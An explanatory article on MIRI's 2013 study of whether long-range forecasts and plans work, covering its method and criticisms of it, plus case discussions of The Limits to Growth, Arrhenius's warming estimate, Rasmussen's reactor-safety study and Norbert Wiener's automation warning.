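# The 2013 MIRI study of how well long-range forecasts and plans worked

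## What MIRI asked in 2013 and how it looked for an answer

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a small historical study of whether people can usefully plan for events decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and by 2013 its aim was to make sure that AI smarter than humans would be good for society. Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI at the time, gave the study to a researcher named Jonah Sinick. MIRI published the first results on 4 September 2013 in a blog post, *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, along with the emails the two men had exchanged over the summer. Muehlhauser later moved to the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and continued to work on long-range forecasting there in pieces such as *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015).

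MIRI's staff wanted to do research that would help people manage AI-related events at least a few decades away, which only makes sense if work done now can have a predictable effect that far ahead. MIRI therefore turned to history to find out how effectively people can plan for future decades and which factors separate successful plans from failed ones.

### Aaronson's doubt and Muehlhauser's version of it

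The project began as a reply to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist and blogger, who had asked how anyone should act on the conclusion that AIs might be unfriendly to humans, given how little anyone knew about AI. Aaronson had long held a similar view. In an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia" and saw relatively little worth saying about it in the meantime. One of his reasons was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.

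Aaronson's objection combined two doubts, one about timing and one about knowing what to do. To separate them, Muehlhauser asked whether Aaronson would still object if he shared Muehlhauser's much earlier spread of probable dates for AI. Aaronson answered that if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change.

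Muehlhauser had already written an article about when AI might arrive. He then raised a harder objection. Even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how can anyone know what to do about it so far in advance? In the first email of his exchange with Sinick, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), he acknowledged that this was not exactly Aaronson's objection. He wanted Sinick to help him "steel-man" it, which means putting it in its strongest form before answering it.

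Aaronson has since given up the premise. In December 2023 he wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take seriously the prospect of AI transforming civilization within a decade or so. He had thought of himself as radically uncertain, but he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, so in practice he was guessing that things would stay the same. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did. His change of mind doesn't answer the objection Muehlhauser chose to pursue, because a person can be quite sure that AI is coming and still have no idea which actions today would make it go better.

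### The proposition and what hung on it

Muehlhauser asked Sinick to test a proposition, which he labeled P, that people today will find it very hard to improve how a particular far-off event turns out by acting directly on it. He listed three ways such an action could go wrong: its effects could fade before the event, it could have no bearing on the event, or it could make things worse.

P is a claim about targeted interventions, which are actions taken now to change one specific distant event. Broad interventions are meant to help people handle whatever crises the future brings. Muehlhauser's examples were improving the institutions that make decisions and spreading habits of clear reasoning. If P is true, the case for targeted interventions weakens and broad ones look better by comparison.

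That mattered a good deal to MIRI because it had just bet on a very targeted intervention. At the start of 2013 Muehlhauser had moved the organization away from research on strategy and toward "Friendly AI research", which MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) describes as work on the technical problems of designing an AI that can improve itself while stably keeping humane values. Much of this work turns philosophical puzzles into mathematical ones. If P held, a theorem proved in 2013 probably would not help whoever built an advanced AI in, say, 2050.

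P would not have undermined the whole plan, though. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained their reasoning to some skeptical outsiders, in a discussion transcribed as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Muehlhauser said MIRI had to make technical progress because no one else would. But he also expected technical work to attract stronger thinkers than strategy research could and to interest academics more, and he thought some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems. Those benefits arrive early and don't depend on a result lasting for decades.

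Sinick leaned toward P when he started. In July he posted an introduction to the project on the forum LessWrong, under the name JonahS. A commenter called Shmi replied that the "fog of the future" kept him from taking MIRI more seriously, because he had too little confidence that anything he did would affect the risk from AI in a known direction. Sinick answered that his own position was close to this, but that he would change his mind if he learned of a non-negligible chance of human-level AI within 20 years (JonahS 2013, *Can we know what to do about AI?*). Timing mattered here, as it did with Aaronson. Sinick then asked Shmi about policies to cut the emissions that deplete the ozone layer. Shmi answered that nobody needs counterfactual history for that case, because experiments had confirmed the link between the chemicals and the damage. That's a fair point, and it suggests looking at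 how well the people acting in the historical cases understood the cause they were trying to change.

### Choosing and sorting the cases

Muehlhauser and Sinick brainstormed the list of cases. They wanted long-range forecasts, meaning forecasts about events ten or more years ahead, that somebody had acted on. Three of the candidates were supposed successes from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and a co-author had written for an earlier paper, as evidence that people sometimes reason usefully about the distant future. They were the physicist Leo Szilard's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction, the chemist Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Norman Rasmussen's 1975 report on the safety of nuclear reactors. The co-authors had cut the paragraph because they had no time to check their interpretation of the events.

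Readers on LessWrong proposed more cases. Sinick passed over asteroid tracking because he wanted cases that involved more speculation. He also rejected long construction projects and saving for retirement, since people doing those things have clear precedents to follow. James Miller suggested the emperor Constantine, who chose Constantinople as his capital because it was easy to defend, long before (Miller thought) any barbarians threatened it. Sinick suspected that this example was too old to be relevant. Miller replied that age shouldn't matter if the question is whether humans can carry out long-term plans at all. Sinick's criteria kept the cases closer to the problem of AI, an event with no precedent, but they also left fewer cases to study and made the selection depend heavily on one man's judgment.

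The emails run from 15 June to 14 August 2013. Sinick did the research alone, and much of it was quick. On 22 June he sent Muehlhauser his first reports on Arrhenius, Rasmussen and Szilard within about an hour and a half. Six days later Muehlhauser sent back a list of further "shallow investigations" to help them decide which cases deserved a deeper look. Sinick posted interim notes on LessWrong between 10 and 27 July. In his last emails, on 14 August, he went through the cases he had barely touched. For the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, he had read the Wikipedia article and its references.

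The best feature of the method is that MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole exchange with only minor editing. Readers can see Sinick form a low opinion of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on population and resources, and then reverse it after reading the book. They can also see how limited some of the research was. When a reader later challenged one of his statements, Sinick replied that making sure every claim in the emails was justified would have been "prohibitively time consuming".

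MIRI published early on purpose, after looking at only a few cases, to find out whether readers thought the project worth continuing and how to improve it. It warned that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions. The post sorted the cases into four groups:

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Examined, with findings | *The Limits to Growth*; Arrhenius on warming; the mathematician Norbert Wiener on automation |
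| Unlikely to help | Rasmussen's reactor study; Szilard's patent; Cold War efforts to win decades later; several cases of scientists with ethical worries about their work |
| Needing many more hours | China's one-child policy; a Ford Foundation think tank's influence on India's response to its 1991 financial crisis |
| Not yet investigated | Eric Drexler on nanotechnology; Asilomar; asteroid detection; the Green Revolution; cryptography; early efforts against global warming; deliberate long-term pushes for scientific breakthroughs; *Silent Spring*; *The Population Bomb*; the Worldwatch Institute's reports; *Our Common Future* |

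Three of the twenty entries produced findings, but they don't fit P well, because P is about actions. Arrhenius and the *Limits* team are mainly known for forecasts, so their cases are better evidence of whether people can see decades ahead than of whether they can change what happens. The one-child policy and the Indian think tank are much closer to what Muehlhauser wanted to know about, but Sinick couldn't settle either one. Both depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Chinese birth rates, for example, had already fallen steeply in the 1970s, before the policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the later decline the policy caused. Muehlhauser had anticipated this difficulty and recommended two chapters by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the pitfalls of counterfactual history.

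In his review of the year, Muehlhauser judged that the study had made "only small steps" toward a good test of MIRI's assumptions. A typical in-depth post of this kind took MIRI 10 to 60 person-hours, whereas he thought the field might need ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a single 2:1 update on an important strategic question. A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, and it raises a probability of 50% to about 67%. He also wanted to do a little initial work on the study's question so that other researchers could take it up more easily.

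### The background reading

Sinick read the statistician Nate Silver's popular book *The Signal and the Noise* for general lessons about forecasting, and posted his notes as *Some highlights from Nate Silver's "The Signal and the Noise"* (2013). Much of what he noted concerns overfitting, which is tuning a model so closely to past data that it treats chance variation as a pattern. A simple model of how baseball players decline with age beat an elaborate one that divided players into classes. Attempts to improve on the basic statistical law relating the size of earthquakes to their frequency have mostly done worse than the law itself.

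Overconfidence was another theme. Before the 2008 financial crisis, forecasters estimated the default rate on certain mortgage securities at 0.12%, and investors accepted the figure without allowing for the chance that the model behind it was wrong. Silver recommends looking at a problem from several angles and combining the answers. According to Sinick's notes, averaging experts' forecasts gives results about 15 to 20% better than the average individual expert's.

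People forecast well where they quickly learn whether they were right, and weather forecasters are the clearest example. Sinick told Muehlhauser that weather forecasters' success had made him more hopeful about predicting things several decades out, but added that they have very good feedback loops. That difference somewhat weakens his reason for hope, because a meteorologist can check a forecast the next day, while someone forecasting thirty years ahead may see one or two results in a career.

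The study's other borrowed idea is the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, which comes from a line the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous: "the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Tetlock, who scored large numbers of experts' political forecasts, used the labels for two styles of thinking. He found that hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big idea, forecast worse than foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Silver's chapter on political prediction describes the good forecaster in much the same way, as someone who works across disciplines, states probabilities and trusts observation over theory.

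Muehlhauser had told Sinick to read *Expert Political Judgment*, the book where Tetlock reports this research, but Sinick said in his final email that he hadn't. He still used Tetlock's label "hedgehog" in the published findings to explain what went wrong with one forecaster, Wiener. The label may well fit, but Sinick applied it without having studied how Tetlock decided who was a hedgehog or how large the difference in accuracy was.

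Skipping Tetlock also made it easier to miss a qualification that a commenter supplied under the notes on Silver. In 2010 Tetlock objected that he had never said experts do no better than chance, though people often summarize his work that way. Experts do far better than chance at picking out the plausible outcomes from everything that could happen. A layperson, for example, may not know who is running in an election in Myanmar. Once the list has been narrowed to plausible candidates, experts struggle to beat a coin flip by much. Drawing up the right short list might by itself be worth a lot for planning decades ahead.

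### The trouble with famous cases

Carl Shulman, who also researched risks from AI, made the most serious criticism of the method in one of the first comments on Sinick's July post. He pointed out that many of the cases were well known because somebody had been prescient or had made a big difference. The ratio of successes to failures in such a list is therefore "almost meaningless", he wrote, although systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be interesting.

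Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and asked what selection effect Shulman had in mind. He wrote that, in any case, "we're not simply counting successes and failures" and that he and Muehlhauser were already looking at the differences.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. One well-documented case can show that something is possible, or how a plan failed, even if the case isn't typical. But selection distorts comparisons as well as counts. Suppose ten scientists in 1900 made bold long-range forecasts from simple physics, and one turned out to be right. A list drawn up from memory a century later would include that one and leave out the other nine, making simple physics look like a reliable way to forecast. People also remember notorious failures (*The Population Bomb* is on MIRI's list), so it isn't clear which way the list as a whole is skewed.

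In September a reader of the published findings suggested defining a domain and studying every long-term prediction in it. The sample might be the first 100 studies that a database returns for a fixed set of keywords. Researchers could then count successes properly, because they would choose the cases before knowing how any of them came out. Sinick's reply to Shulman, written two months earlier, doesn't address this proposal. Another reader was puzzled that the list had no Soviet five-year plans and no peace settlements such as Versailles or Vienna. Either would make a natural domain, since historians can list the plans and the treaties without regard to how well they worked.

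A third reader pointed out that even a complete sample would leave a problem, because people sometimes heed a warning and avoid the danger. Silver makes the same point about disease outbreaks, where a forecast can prompt measures that make it wrong. Someone who scored forecasts by whether they came true would count such a warning as a failure, although it would be the best outcome for MIRI's purposes.

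## The Limits to Growth, Arrhenius on warming and Rasmussen on reactor accidents

Some of the forecasts on MIRI's list came from explicit calculations, so a reader can check the reasoning as well as the outcome. *The Limits to Growth* covered the whole world economy, while Svante Arrhenius dealt only with warming and Norman Rasmussen only with the chance of reactor accidents. Of the three works, the emails show Sinick reading only *Limits*.

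### The world model

The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials, wanted to understand how problems such as poverty, pollution and population growth affect one another. It commissioned a study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues presented the results to general readers in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies.

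The team's computer model, World3, has five sectors: population, farming, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, compares it to an oil refinery, with vats, pipes and valves. The vats hold stocks such as people, farmland and factories. Flows such as births and depreciation fill or drain them, and the size of each flow depends on the levels elsewhere. The computer starts with values for 1900 and updates levels and flows in turn until 2100. Only 33 of the roughly 150 equations describe the stocks and flows themselves. The rest link them, for example by relating life expectancy to health spending. The modelers also had to supply more than 400 numbers based on their knowledge of the real world.

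In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did before 1970. Industry grows until it has to spend so much of its capital on getting scarce resources that it can no longer replace worn-out factories. Industrial output collapses, and so does farming, which by then depends on fertilizer and machinery. Population keeps rising for a while and then falls as food and medical care run short. When the team assumed twice the resources, pollution ended growth instead. They then added recycling, pollution controls, higher crop yields and perfect birth control, and in every case growth stopped before 2100.

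Meadows and colleagues stated their main result as a conditional forecast. They predicted that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity."

A formula in the book shows why more resources helped so little. Suppose known reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows by a fraction *r* each year. After *T* years, people will have used up (e^(rT) − 1)/r times today's annual consumption. Setting that equal to *s* gives the lifetime of the reserves:

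T = ln(rs + 1)/r

For chromium, *s* was 420 years and *r* was 2.6%, so rs + 1 is 11.92. Its natural logarithm is about 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. Five times the reserves would last only 154 years. Halving the growth rate instead would extend the original 95 years to about 144, almost as long as with five times the reserves.

The standard run assumed enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year (a round number for illustration), the formula implies they would last 60 years, until about 2030. Doubling the resources would add only 16 years. World3 is more complicated than this formula, but the example shows how much its results depend on growth continuing.

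### Sinick changes his mind

Sinick's first impressions of The Limits to Growth came mostly from what other people had written about it. He then looked up the authors' ages and credentials, which he discussed in his emails with Muehlhauser. Donella Meadows was about 31 when the book came out, Dennis Meadows about 30 and Jørgen Randers about 27. Randers and the fourth author, William Behrens, had not finished their doctorates. Sinick wrote that he wouldn't expect four people so young to predict the future well even if they were the smartest people he knew.

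He also thought the team had missed or underrated substitution, in which people switch to something else when a material becomes expensive. He knew of no similar project that had succeeded, and he thought only Donella Meadows had a strong record. On 22 June he concluded that the project had been "a priori doomed to failure" and that he could consider the investigation complete. He drew a lesson for MIRI, whose staff were also young and inexperienced.

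Muehlhauser replied the same afternoon, asking whether the analysis had in fact been wrong. He wanted to know if the authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Without knowing that, he wrote, the two of them could only guess how age and prestige relate to predictive power. Sinick looked through a synopsis of the book's thirty-year update, found the support for its views very weak, and put the case aside to work on Arrhenius.

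On 7 July, after reading most of the original book, he reported a very different impression and now thought that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it. In *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, Sinick (2013) praised the authors for qualifying their claims carefully, making few if any strong ones, and discussing substitution at length. He also wrote that they made no policy recommendations.

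Sinick was right about substitution. The Limits to Growth treats it most directly in the second chapter, in a separate model of chromium that includes ore quality, mining technology, prices and substitutes. In that model chromium lasts 125 years, by which time users have switched to other materials for 60% of its original uses. Sinick was also right that the book disclaimed exact predictions. It deliberately leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and states that none of the computer outputs is a prediction.

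But he went too far in saying that Meadows and colleagues made few strong claims, since they also made some that were strong, though conditional. They wrote that, without major change, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." They also said that if demand kept growing exponentially, most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, even under the most optimistic assumptions about discoveries, technology, substitution or recycling.

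His statement about policy is true only in a narrow sense. The authors said they could offer very little about practical, day-by-day steps, and they called their rule that births must equal deaths an experimental device, "not necessarily a political recommendation." But they also wanted a program of action to begin while study continued, and wrote that "the general direction for action is obvious": society should deliberately limit the growth of population and capital. In one comparison, they found that if a package of stabilizing policies began in 2000 instead of 1975, the stable state was no longer sustainable.

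The Club of Rome's executive committee was more specific in a commentary printed in the same volume. It asked rich countries to slow the growth of their material output while helping poorer ones develop faster, and it wanted significant change within the decade. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who built the prototype of World3, went further. According to Hayes, he recommended to a congressional committee that investment in industry and food production be cut to slow population growth.

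*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a political reading of the model, makes the related point that every path relying on growth in the model's scenarios ends in collapse, whether the economy is capitalist or socialist. Muehlhauser had asked whether anyone carried out the book's recommendations and what effect they had. Sinick treated the book as having no recommendations, which left that question open and made the book look less relevant to planning than it is.

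### Critics and later data

Hayes approached the World3 model sympathetically and agrees that exponential growth can't last, but after studying its workings he called it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument." He objects that it lumps coal, iron, diamonds and building stone into a single resource, and pesticides and nuclear waste into a single pollutant. He also objects that the modelers had to make many choices with little evidence, such as whether to add or multiply the effects of food, health care, crowding and pollution on life expectancy. They also gave no statistical analysis of the errors in their inputs.

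Hayes contrasts this with climate models, which rest on well-understood physics and decades of measurements. Other critics were harsher. A group at the University of Sussex wrote a rebuttal longer than the book, and the energy researcher Vaclav Smil dismissed the whole exercise as misinformation. *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a hostile Foresight Institute post, claims that changing just three of the model's parameters by 10% prevents the collapse. If that is right, it badly weakens the team's argument that the general pattern hardly depends on exact numbers.

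Some critics also attacked a forecast that The Limits to Growth never made, that the world would run out of resources or collapse by 2000. This misreading probably came in part from its resource table, which gives gold 9 years and petroleum 20. Those figures assume that use keeps growing and nobody adds to the known reserves. The Limits to Growth goes on to say that actual availability would depend on many other factors.

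*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner 2008) checked the scenarios against data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run matched the data well. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) reached the same result with newer data. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios with data available in 2019 and found that two fit best, one with more resources and one with rapid technological progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a milder decline, but the two had hardly diverged by 2020, so she could not tell from the data which was right.

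That is a problem for all of these comparisons. Most of the scenarios rise together for decades and differ mainly in what happens after growth ends. In his first email about the book, Sinick had passed on a similar warning from his friend Vipul Naik that a model can be right in its modest claims about the near future and still be wrong in its bold claims about the distant future. The authors themselves wrote that their model was valid only up to the point in each graph where growth stops and collapse begins.

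The newest comparison doesn't solve this problem. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted a later version of World3 to fit the data better. The adjusted model still showed overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peaked higher and a few years later. Because the model was tuned to past data, its agreement with those data is a weak test of it.

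A real test of the standard run is close, though. In Herrington's own account for the Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), welfare in that run stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030. World population was still growing in 2026. Even if no collapse comes, the original forecast will be hard to score, because it was conditional on trends continuing unchanged, and population growth has fallen from about 2% a year around 1970 to less than 1%.

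The book also repeated numerical forecasts from other experts, which are easier to judge. One was a world population of 7 billion in 2000, when the true figure was a little over 6 billion. Another was more than 900,000 megawatts of nuclear power in the United States by the same year, about nine times what the country had. A forecast of carbon dioxide was much closer, at 380 parts per million in 2000 against a measured level of about 370.

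### Arrhenius on warming

In 1896, Arrhenius used measurements of infrared radiation from the moon to estimate how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapor absorb heat. He then calculated by hand how a rise in carbon dioxide would change the temperature at different latitudes. He found that each doubling would warm the Earth by about 5 to 6°C.

His result has the form

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S, the climate sensitivity, is the warming from one doubling. The logarithm means that going from 280 to 560 ppm has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. Climate scientists still use this relation as a good approximation. Their value for S is lower: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

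The carbon dioxide concentration was about 280 ppm before industrialization and about 425 ppm by the mid-2020s. The base-2 logarithm of 425/280 is 0.60, so this increase has about 60% of the warming effect of a doubling. It would eventually cause 1.8°C of warming under the IPCC's best estimate and 3.0 to 3.6°C under Arrhenius's figures. The Earth has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far, but that isn't directly comparable, because the oceans delay the warming and other gases and particles also affect it.

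Muehlhauser's discarded paragraph credited Arrhenius with predicting the effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide "within 2°C", which is generous. Arrhenius's 1896 figure is 2 to 3°C above the IPCC's best estimate, or nearly twice as large, although he later lowered it to about 4°C. The comparison is with modern estimates and not with an observed doubling, since carbon dioxide has risen by only about half. It still has some value because the IPCC's estimate draws on measured warming and evidence about ancient climates, as well as on computer models.

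Sinick wrote that Arrhenius had the right equation but greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels. Arrhenius expected the rise that has now taken place to take thousands of years, and it took little more than a century. Sinick also thought Arrhenius was wrong to expect warming to be good for people, with milder weather in cold countries and bigger harvests. He pointed out that anyone who had burned more coal to bring about these benefits would have done more harm than good.

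Sinick was less reliable on the science. He wrote that Arrhenius mostly ignored how extra carbon dioxide would change other influences on temperature. But Arrhenius did account for the most important one, the extra water vapor that warmer air holds, which traps more heat.

Sinick also used prestige again to judge a dispute. The physicist Knut Ångström had argued that more carbon dioxide would make no difference, because the gas already absorbed all the radiation it could. Sinick suggested heavily discounting Ångström's view if Arrhenius was the more accomplished scientist, though he noted that he hadn't looked further. This time the method led to the right answer, but the physics gives a much better reason to reject Ångström's argument. Heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where more carbon dioxide does make a difference.

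Sinick concluded overall that the case should lower one's confidence in the usefulness of predicting the far future. In a later email the same day, he still called it a striking example of a correct and controversial prediction about something many decades away. Both judgments hold up. Arrhenius's case shows that a person can get a physical mechanism right a century ahead. But someone deciding what to do in 1896 would also have needed to know how soon the warming would come and whether it would be good, and Arrhenius was wrong about both. People also largely ignored his work, which is little evidence about the forecast's quality but limits how useful it could have been.

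### Rasmussen on reactor accidents

Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in 1975 as WASH-1400. His team broke possible accidents into chains of failures, such as a leaking pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start, and combined the probabilities of the steps. They estimated that a reactor's core would be seriously damaged about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

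In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sinick noted that nuclear plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years by then. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of accidents in that time is 500/20,000, or 0.025, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%. If the true rate had been one in 1,000 reactor-years, the probability would have been about 39%. The accident was therefore about 16 times as likely under the higher rate, which is substantial evidence that Rasmussen's figure was too low.

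Sinick added the qualification that the study's reactor designs did not include the Three Mile Island type. This is only partly right. Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Surry, like Three Mile Island, has a pressurized-water reactor, but a different company designed it, and the Three Mile Island design left operators less time to react when cooling failed. The difference affects the exact probability, but the accident still falls within the study's subject, especially since people were using the results for the two plants to judge American reactors in general.

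American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with no second meltdown at a commercial plant. Rasmussen's rate gives about a 22% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the American record alone doesn't refute him. Worldwide, reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, for which his rate predicts about one accident. There have been three major ones: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different from anything in the study, but two of the reactors that melted at Fukushima were of the same general type as Peach Bottom.

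Muehlhauser had instead praised the study for predicting details of Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed. This praise is partly justified. Safety experts had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. But Muehlhauser was wrong that no nuclear accidents had happened before the study. A reactor at Windscale in England had caught fire in 1957, and some fuel had melted at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966.

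Sinick was wary of this kind of praise. He noticed that the report mentioned tidal waves as a possible cause of disaster, decades before a tsunami struck Fukushima. But the report ran to 21 volumes, and a reader who knows what happened can easily find a passage that fits. In his emails to Muehlhauser, he set the case aside because many people were already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialized, and the report contained a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones. Muehlhauser agreed that they didn't need to investigate it further.

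The first two reasons are sensible, since MIRI wanted to know about dangers that few people had noticed. The last is weaker, because a large set of numerical predictions is just what a researcher needs to measure a forecaster's accuracy, provided the researcher scores all of them and not only the ones that came true.

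## Wiener, Szilard and other attempts to act on a forecast

Unlike Arrhenius, Norbert Wiener tried to change the outcome he predicted. He was a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the late 1940s he tried to warn American unions that computers would soon put their members out of work.

### Wiener's warning to the unions

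In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener argued that computers connected to sensors and motors would replace simple human judgment in offices and factories, as earlier machines had replaced human muscle. He called an automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept the same conditions. He expected so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke."

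In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A large industrial company had asked Wiener to advise it on automatic controls, and he had refused. He told Reuther he would have recommended building a small, cheap computer, feeding it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and letting it drive the machinery. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers out of the factories.

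Wiener suggested that the union either help make the machines and keep the profits for labor, or try to suppress the idea altogether. He offered to support either course without pay, but warned that his silence would not stop others from having the same idea.

Sinick told Muehlhauser that Reuther was more responsive than the union leaders Wiener had approached earlier in the decade. But the unions never did the coordinated planning that Wiener thought society needed.

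### Sinick's case that Wiener was naive

Sinick set out his criticism in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013). He granted that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s. But he read from a graph that total unemployment was around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. He thought outsourcing might explain even that small rise.

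To explain why the disaster never came, Sinick used an example from Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). An economy has 30 units of labor, and making a hot dog takes 2 units while making a bun takes 1. Automation then cuts the labor for a hot dog to 1 unit.

| | Labor on hot dogs | Labor on buns | Idle labor | Hot dogs in buns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
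| After, with the same output | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After workers move | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Wiener's forecast stops at the second row, where a third of the labor is idle. Economists expect the economy to reach the third row, because idle workers can be hired and people want more to eat. In that row, five units of labor have moved from hot dogs to buns, and everyone can have 50% more food. The example assumes that people can change jobs and that the new jobs still need people.

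Sinick thought Wiener had gone wrong by relying on one relatively strong argument instead of many weak ones. In his view, Wiener should have given more weight to conventional wisdom, tried to find out why others didn't share his fears, and studied how earlier inventions had affected employment. MIRI attributed Wiener's error to "hedgehog" thinking in its published findings.

The criticism of Wiener's economics is mostly fair. Wiener himself wrote that the timing depended largely on economic matters, on which he was no expert. But in his book he did look at the question from several angles: what computers would cost in mass production, which industries would adopt them first, how a war would change the timing, and why businesses would ignore the damage.

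Readers also objected to Sinick's use of the unemployment rate, which counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. One commenter pointed out that the share of American men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick replied that more men were now students, more lived long enough to retire, and more had wives with jobs. Those are good reasons, but they don't explain the whole decline. Among men aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, the share has fallen from about 97% in the 1950s to about 89%. Economists disagree about how much of that fall automation caused.

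### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, thought Sinick had misread Wiener. He thought the condition for Wiener's forecast had not yet been met, so the forecast hadn't failed. He quoted Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which predicts that once the new industrial revolution is complete, a person of average ability will have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. Wei Dai took this to mean that machines would be able to do any job an average person could do.

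The hot-dog example doesn't cover that situation. If a machine can do an hour of anyone's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $2 for it, whether the work is making hot dogs or buns. A person who needs $10 an hour to live then has no job worth taking. Another commenter similarly argued that everyone might find work in a perfectly efficient market, but at a penny an hour. Sinick answered that the wage would have to be higher because people wouldn't work for so little, but employers who can use a machine instead have no need to raise their offer.

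Wei Dai also doubted that Wiener had seen the problem as urgent. He could find no date for the forecast, and as far as he could tell Wiener had only written a few letters to two or three union officials. Sinick thought Wiener had expected trouble fairly soon, or he would not have gone to the unions of his own day.

Sinick was right about the timing, because both the letter to Reuther and *The Human Use of Human Beings* give a period of ten to twenty years. The book also counts against Wei Dai's reading of what Wiener meant. The machines it describes would run factories and do clerical work, and Wiener expected corner groceries and small garages to escape them.

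Wiener therefore made a dated forecast about factory and office machines and, in *Cybernetics*, an undated one about the end of the process. The dated forecast failed. Counting from the 1949 letter, the crisis should have come between 1959 and 1969. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* shows annual unemployment of 5.9% in 1949, a peak of 6.7% in 1961 and 3.5% in 1969. The forecast also fails if counted from the 1954 edition, since the highest rate between 1964 and 1974 was 5.9%.

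Wiener came closer to being right about the technology. In *AI panics* (2016), the linguist Mark Liberman called Wiener's dates a "radical underestimate" because Wiener had not realized how hard it would be to make machines recognize patterns and control complicated movements. A reader replied that General Motors put its first robot on an assembly line in 1961.

The sharpest dispute was over the claim in MIRI's September findings that Wiener "doesn't seem to have updated much in response to incoming evidence". Wei Dai asked what evidence this meant. Sinick answered that he had made the claim in the emails without justifying it, no longer remembered what he had in mind, and might not have had good reasons. He guessed that he had relied on a general belief that people rarely seek out other views. Wei Dai objected that a study meant to gather evidence shouldn't report its author's prior beliefs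 as findings. Sinick said he didn't necessarily stand by the remark.

He still stood by the lesson he drew for MIRI, which was that Wiener's case was no evidence that people can't make predictions about AI, because Wiener's method was bad. He added that the same lesson followed if Wei Dai was right and Wiener hadn't been wrong at all. That is true, but it also means the case contributed almost nothing to the study. MIRI's page still includes the sentence about updating, with no correction.

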